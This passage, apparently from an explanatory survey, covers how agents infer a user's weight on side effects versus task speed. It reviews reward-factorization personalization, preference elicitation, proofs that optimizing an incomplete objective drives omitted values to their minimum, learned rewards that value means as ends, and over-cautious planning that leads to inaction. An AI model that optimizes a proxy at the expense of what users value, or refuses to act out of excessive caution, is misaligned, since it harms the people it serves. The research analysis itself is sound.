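| Inspection | Easy to read and dispute | Easy to display but sometimes hard to interpret |
| New trade-offs | Often not covered | Covered, though the answer may be wrong |

TellOnce deals with some conflicts by giving the user's current instructions priority over saved rules. That doesn't help when two saved rules conflict, such as one to finish quickly and one to run every test. If the agent had a weight for each minute spent and each untested change, it could compare the time the tests would take with the changes that would go untested without them.

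Hedwig's published weights show why numbers can be hard to inspect. After training on the cautious developer's decisions, the weight on risky types of change had moved towards automatic approval, while after training on the permissive developer's, it had moved towards asking. Both shifts are the opposite of what those decisions should have produced, unless other weights compensated. A developer would notice and correct a mistaken written rule much more easily.

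### Weights over several reward models

Some researchers do learn numerical weights for language models, but mostly for the style and content of answers. A *reward model* scores a model's responses, usually to match people's preferences. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, represent a user's reward as a weighted sum of several base scores:

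reward = w · φ(response).

Here φ is the list of base scores, which all users share, and w is the user's weight vector. One base score might reflect how short a response is, and another how formal it is. The method, called PReF, works as follows:

1. **Learn the base scores.** The researchers collect many users' judgements of the same pairs of responses and arrange them in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, gives a first estimate of the users' weights and the pairs' scores. Training then adjusts both to predict the judgements under the noisy-choice model, with a penalty on large weights.
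2. **Choose a question for a new user.** The base scores are now fixed, so only w is unknown. Let d be the list of differences in base scores between two responses. PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of dᵀH⁻¹d, which measures how uncertain the predicted preference is. The matrix H records what earlier questions have covered:

   H = a × I + Σ p(1 − p) × ddᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, a is a small constant, and p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response in an earlier pair. A language model generates two responses that differ in the chosen direction. The user picks one, and PReF finds the weights w that best fit all the answers so far. It then chooses another direction and repeats the process. For each later request, the system can use the weights to generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward.

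Suppose a is 0.1 and the user has answered four questions about responses that differed by 1 in shortness and not at all in formality. If p was 0.5 each time, those questions add 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the entry for shortness in H. The uncertainty is now 1/1.1 = 0.91 for a pair that differs by 1 only in shortness and 1/0.1 = 10 for a pair that differs by 1 only in formality, so the next question should be about formality.

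In tests with simulated judgements, PReF needed 15 questions to match the results from more than 40 random ones. In another test, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The researchers used the first 15 answers to learn each volunteer's weights and the other 15 to test those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. However, the study didn't include responses based on average weights, so some of the improvement may have come from tastes that most volunteers shared.

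Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* by splitting each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They found no reliable benefit from the personal part in PRISM or Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's judgements of chatbot responses. In Community Alignment, where 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Fitting personal weights to new users from only five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

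The method did work on simulated users with strongly opposed tastes, whose own weights predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. Differences between real users may therefore be weaker, or take a form the method can't represent. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tested PReF on PRISM, but they added judgements from language models because the original participants had not judged the same pairs.

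Other results are more favourable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) represent each user's preferences as a probability distribution that narrows with more comparisons. They report better predictions than a single shared reward model on three benchmarks, including PRISM. Unlike Eldagla and colleagues, they trained the underlying language model as well as the weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives every new user the same starting weights, chosen so that a few examples are enough to adapt them.

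To use PReF for side effects, researchers would need base scores for an agent's actions. If one score measured only task performance and another only side effects, λ would be the ratio of their weights. But many sets of base scores and weights give the same predictions, and a learned score may mix task performance with side effects. The agent would then have to calculate λ by comparing how much the total reward changes with one more side effect and with one more unit of task performance.

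### Instructions or choices

Choices may not reveal more than a clear written instruction. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote a prompt describing their preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the choices or the prompt to predict the same person's choices in 13 new pairs. Bonus payments gave people a reason to choose honestly and write a useful prompt.

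| Information given to Claude | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over people's own prompts was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two well-chosen lottery questions were enough to match the prompts. The result for prompts written by Claude suggests that text can convey these preferences about as well as choices can, but that people find such text hard to write.

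A standard economic model also did as well as Claude, which had read all of each person's earlier choices. The economic model had a parameter for each person's attitude to risk and allowed for random errors, and it predicted 75% of the new choices correctly.

Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. People weren't good at telling which would work better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better option, which was not significantly more than chance.

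When a person's choices and prompt implied different answers, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. An agent with both an instruction file and a history of corrections may therefore behave differently depending on its model. The experiment covered only choices under risk, where a few numbers describe each option completely. Many side effects are harder to describe, and a user may not think of them until they happen.

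### Which robotics results have been tested

| Idea from robotics | Test with language models |
|---|---|
| Corrections can improve behaviour in later tasks | Zhou and colleagues, mainly with simulated users |
| Feedback after acting reveals changed preferences | Liang and colleagues, with simulated users |
| A few comparisons can determine a user's weights | Shenfeld and colleagues, with 28 people, for chat responses only |
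| Approvals and refusals can train numerical weights | Shukla and colleagues, with invented decisions |
| Corrections can determine λ | None of these studies |
| The effort and timing of a correction are informative | None of these studies |
| A poor fit can reveal a missing feature | None of these studies |

The basic correction rule would be easy to try on a coding agent. Suppose the agent fixes a bug in 10 minutes but also edits four unrelated files. The developer tells it to redo the work more carefully, and the second attempt takes 14 minutes and changes one unrelated file. The feature differences are the same as for routes A and B, and λ would be in minutes per unrelated file.

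The agent could raise the wrong weight, as a robot could after a clumsy push on its arm, because the developer may have objected to a single file or to the way the agent wrote the code. But a developer can explain the correction in words, and a language model is well suited to using that explanation.

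## What happens when the inferred weight is wrong?

A wrong estimate of λ does no harm if the robot still chooses the right route. For a user with λ = 5, that is route B, which has a cost of 19, and the robot takes it for any estimate between 4/3 and 6. With an estimate of 1, the robot takes route A, which has a cost of 30 for this user, 11 more than B. With an estimate of 7, it takes route C, which has a cost of 20, only 1 more than B.

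### Too low and too high

If the robot overestimates λ, it spends too many minutes avoiding stains. Route C takes 10 minutes longer than route A, so the user's loss from this error is at most 10 minutes, and it reaches 10 only if the user doesn't mind stains at all. If the robot underestimates λ, it leaves too many stains, and the loss grows with the true λ.

| True λ | Best route | Regret if the robot takes A | Regret if the robot takes C |
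|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 11 | 1 |
| 8 | C | 22 | 0 |
| 20 | C | 70 | 0 |

For errors in either direction,

regret ≤ |estimated λ − true λ| × difference in stains between the chosen route and the best one.

A small error can therefore lead to a large loss in a new setting. If two routes through a warehouse differ by 1,000 stains, an error of 0.2 in λ could lose up to 200 minutes.

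Too much caution is the worse error when time is short. Suppose the box holds a first-aid kit for an injured person, so each minute matters ten times as much as usual. A user's normal λ of 3 falls to 0.3, and route A is best, with a cost of 11.2 minutes. A robot that still uses an estimate of 7 takes route C and loses 8.8 minutes, each worth ten ordinary ones. A robot that ignores stains takes A and loses nothing. A very high λ can also stop an agent from acting at all, which would be dangerous in a moving car.

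### When something the user values has no weight

If an agent doesn't measure something the user values, that thing effectively has zero weight. The robot can do limited damage because it has only three routes to choose from. A more capable agent has more options, and one of them may save a second by ruining something the agent doesn't measure.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that the user values. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

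Their main example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, which gives the highest possible total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

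Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the user's utility eventually falls below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible to achieve or worse than that level. They express this as a requirement that certain sets of states be *compact*.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss unless the omitted attribute can also fall far enough. In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and an agent that maximizes only happiness ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if both started at 3, but a gain if both started at 2. Compactness is also too strong, since it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad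 things can get, and an incomplete objective can do harm in those cases too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually leaves the user worse off than at the start. This condition is easier to check against a real case. For example, most people would say a home with no quiet at all is worse than their present one, however fast the deliveries. Like the original theorem, Neth's result doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

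Both arguments also assume that the agent can freely trade one attribute for another. In practice, things people value often go together. For example, a route that avoids the rug may also avoid the child asleep on it. This overlap protects the user more from a weak agent than from a strong one, because a strong agent can find the rare options that protect one valued thing but not the other.

### Keeping an incomplete objective from doing harm

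Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the agent leaves every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, so any gain on that objective is also a gain for the user. In the second, the user keeps revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the agent changes the world slowly enough between revisions and sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so helps its objective. The user can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies.

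Neth objects that the strongest version requires the user to measure every attribute and how much each one matters. A user who could do that would not need an incomplete objective. Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping the agent when things get worse overall and then trying a better objective. For this, the user only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse, though the agent also has to let the user stop it.

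An objective can also go wrong by rewarding the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the learned reward reflects how promising a situation is instead of how good it is in itself. Any policy that is best for the learned reward then earns an average true reward of −1, although a positive average was possible. Similarly, if the rug robot's user praised routes past a wheel-cleaning station, the robot might learn to value the station itself and park there.

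*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers rewards that mix what people want with an irrelevant feature that their feedback happened to favour. Optimizing such a reward also selects for the irrelevant feature. In a two-option example, this lowers the share of acceptable results, even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability during training.

Good predictions on past feedback are therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimize. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a reward can fit its data closely and still lead to high regret, mainly because optimization takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data. If only one choice in a hundred involved stains, a robot with a badly wrong λ could still predict nearly all the choices. A low enough average error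 guarantees low regret, but no single error level is low enough for every set of data. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training keeps the policy close to its starting point, as is common with language models.

### Errors in the model of the user

To infer λ from behaviour, an agent needs a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred weights.

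In the worst case, an agent can infer badly wrong weights from a person who behaves almost exactly as its model assumes. The researchers can construct such a person when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as pushes of any strength. The squared error in the weights is then more than half the largest possible. However, this person departs from the model only at the exact actions that the agent recorded, so the example is unlikely to describe a real user.

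Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

The divergence measures how much the probabilities of people's actions differ from the model's, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that once raising the weight has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Route B fits this description under the noisy-choice model, because as λ rises from zero, B becomes more likely at first and then less and less likely from then on. But Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

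The researchers tested the relationship on simulated people who underestimated chance or cared too much about the near future. In each test, the agent had to infer one number, such as the reward for reaching a goal. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The agent's estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

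Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that an arbitrarily small error about how a person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the environment, can lead to a very large error in the reward. To see why, suppose potential shaping gives the robot 1,000 points for entering the hallway and takes them back when it leaves. With the right discount factor, these points don't affect the best policy. If the factor is off by 0.01, about 10 points per step remain, which is more than most of the amounts at stake in the rug example, and larger potentials leave more.

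The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different things. Hong and colleagues assume only one set of weights fits the data best, and they measure error in the weights. Skalse and Abate allow a different reward for every combination of situation, action and result, and they measure whether the learned reward ranks policies correctly. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is among them. A robot that only has to learn λ for correctly measured minutes and stains is therefore closer to Hong and colleagues' case. If the user also cares about something the robot doesn't measure, the restriction excludes the true reward, so the reassurance no longer applies.

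A wrong value of β is less serious. With enough data, it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant, as Skalse and Abate and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both note. λ then stays the same, unless the agent has fixed the weight on time, as the rug robot does.

Inferring λ is also harder when users are still learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices improve until their average regret approaches zero. In general, an observer can learn only which action such a person prefers in each situation, not by how much. If a user gradually settles on route B, the observer would learn only that λ is between 4/3 and 6.

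### Why errors persist

Corrections can fix a wrong weight only if the user notices the problem. Four stains on a rug are easy to see, but a user who has only ever watched the robot take route C may not realize that B would save six minutes. If the true λ is 5 and the estimate is 7, the robot may keep taking C indefinitely, although the overestimate does little harm in this example.

Stains that the user doesn't see can make the robot keep underestimating λ, especially if it treats silence as approval. Suppose the robot gives λ = 1 a probability of 95% and λ = 5 a probability of 5%, and β is 0.5. It takes route A while the user, whose λ is 5, is out. If the robot assumes that the user was watching and chose not to switch it to B, the probability of λ = 5 falls to 0.03%. Before that trip, one correction would have been enough to make the robot switch to B, but now it needs six.

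Trust may make this worse if satisfied users stop checking. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied how well people judge agents that represent them. Twelve people in the UK helped design language-model agents that would express their preferences about household energy. Each filled in a survey, which a language model used to write a description of them. In an interview, they corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and revised the description where the answers differed. The participants and their agents then separately answered new questions.

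Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. On the new questions, however, agreement on direction between participants and their agents ranged from full to almost none. The agents' answers were more decisive than the participants' and more similar to one another, and the agents never chose "neither".

The results also show what can happen when an agent applies preferences from one setting to another. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, but one new question was about charging them more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent supported slower charging and the owner opposed it. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on benefits to the power grid. Similarly, a robot that learned λ = 1 on a doormat could apply that weight to an heirloom carpet.

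Fell suggests that helping to build an agent can lead people to trust it too much, partly because they see it improve on the examples they test. But participants gave their ratings without seeing the agents' new answers, and their own views on unfamiliar energy questions may have varied from day to day. Some participants also moved towards the agent's view, so agreement didn't always mean that the agent had learned their preferences. The study was too small for statistical conclusions and didn't measure how often people correct an agent they trust. In the shape-placing experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues, people missed fewer of the better robot's mistakes, but they were supervising every attempt. Whether people check less over months of ordinary use is still unknown.

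### Planning for every weight that fits

An agent can limit the damage by choosing an option that works reasonably well for every weight consistent with the feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, whereas the usual practice is to pick one reward that fits the feedback and treat it as correct.

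Suppose the robot knows only that λ is between 1 and 8. The largest regret for each route occurs at one end of this range.

| Route | Regret if λ = 1 | Regret if λ = 8 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| B | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The robot takes B and can guarantee that the user loses no more than 2 minutes. If that loss is acceptable, the robot doesn't need more feedback. If not, Lazzati and Metelli say it has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

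The robot should minimize worst-case regret here, not worst-case cost. At λ = 8, the costs are 42, 22 and 20, so minimizing worst-case cost would select C, in effect treating every user as the least tolerant one. Worst-case regret also counts the minutes that a tolerant user would lose.

The upper end of the range still strongly affects the robot's choice. If λ could be as high as 20, B's worst-case regret would be 14 and C's would still be 6, so the robot would take C. It switches from B to C when the upper limit passes 12. Corrections from A to B provide only a lower limit on λ, so a robot that relies on them and plans for the worst case will always choose the cleanest route.

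Finding the best worst-case option can be difficult in larger problems. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another. In the rug example, B is better than C by 6 − λ, which could be anything from −2 to 5 minutes. The safest estimate is 1.5 minutes, which is off by at most 3.5 minutes.

### Avoiding the worst outcomes

Worst-case planning ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely λ can determine the route. *Risk-averse* planning is less extreme. One common version averages each option's results over a fixed share of its worst cases, such as the worst 10%, and picks the option with the best average.

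Suppose λ is 3 with a probability of 90% and 20 with a probability of 10%. Route B has a regret of 0 in the first case and 14 in the second, which averages 1.4. Route C has a regret of 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, which averages 2.7. A robot that minimizes average regret takes B. A robot that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes for each route compares 14 with 3 and takes C. The user then gives up an average of 1.3 minutes per trip to avoid a possible regret of 14.

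If the robot averages over the worst half of cases instead, the figures are 2.8 for B and 3 for C, so it takes B again. Someone therefore has to decide what share of the worst cases to include, and the user's feedback about stains doesn't settle that. The method also depends on the probability of extreme weights, which is usually the least supported part of the estimate. It doesn't protect anything the robot doesn't measure.

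### Asking when the answer matters

The robot can often avoid this choice by asking the user, but a question is useful only if the answer could change the route. In the example with λ at 3 or 20, the answer would save an average of 1.4 minutes on the next trip, compared with always taking B. Asking is worthwhile if the user would mind the interruption less than losing 1.4 minutes. If the answer applies to 100 similar trips, it would save 140 minutes on average, so asking once would probably be worthwhile.

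Lindner and colleagues suggest a simpler trigger for requesting feedback, for agents that penalize change in general. When a plan has a high penalty, the agent could ask about it instead of avoiding it. Asking would help most when the plan would also do a lot for the task. In their chemical plant example, the operator could explain that oxygen is harmless before the penalty ruled out the reaction that produces it.

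Asking the user fails when the robot is confidently wrong, as it did for Liang and colleagues' agents with outdated notes. A robot that gives λ = 5 a probability of 0.03% will expect to gain almost nothing from a question. Occasional checks would help, and the robot could also use them to ask whether it is being too careful, since users are unlikely to mention this unprompted.

### Fixed limits

Some harms are too serious to leave to an estimate of λ. A fixed limit, such as never driving over a person's hand, still holds when the estimate is wrong. It suits irreversible harm, because a correction would come too late.

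In the rug example, a limit on stains can reduce the regret from a wrong estimate. If the robot may leave at most one stain, it can't take route A. For a user with λ = 8, an estimate of 1 now leads to route B and a regret of 2 instead of 22. A user with λ = 0 is worse off under the limit, since the best allowed route takes four minutes longer than A.

A limit, like slack, implies exchange rates that depend on the available routes. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the multiplier that makes an agent with a penalty behave as if it had a constraint. Here, an agent limited to one stain takes the same route as an agent with any λ between 4/3 and 6.

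A limit works only if the agent can recognize the harm, and holding everything unmeasured constant is even harder. Every trip also carries some tiny risk of hurting someone, so a robot that must eliminate this risk can't move. The designer has to choose an acceptable probability, which is again a judgement about how much safety is worth.

### When caution leads to inaction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent might do unlimited damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on its own objective, the user's best worst-case choice is to switch the agent off immediately. The user then loses nothing but also gains nothing. To get a better guarantee, they have to assume that the agent doesn't waste resources.

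The rug robot doesn't face this problem while λ is between 1 and 8. If it does nothing, the user moves the box by hand, which takes 24 minutes and leaves five stains. At λ = 8 that adds up to 64, compared with 20 for route C, so inaction has a worst-case regret of at least 44. But if the robot must also allow for unlimited unmeasured damage on any route, and assumes that leaving the box alone is harmless, it will never set off. Someone therefore has to limit the harm a robot considers possible if it is to plan for the worst case and still be useful.
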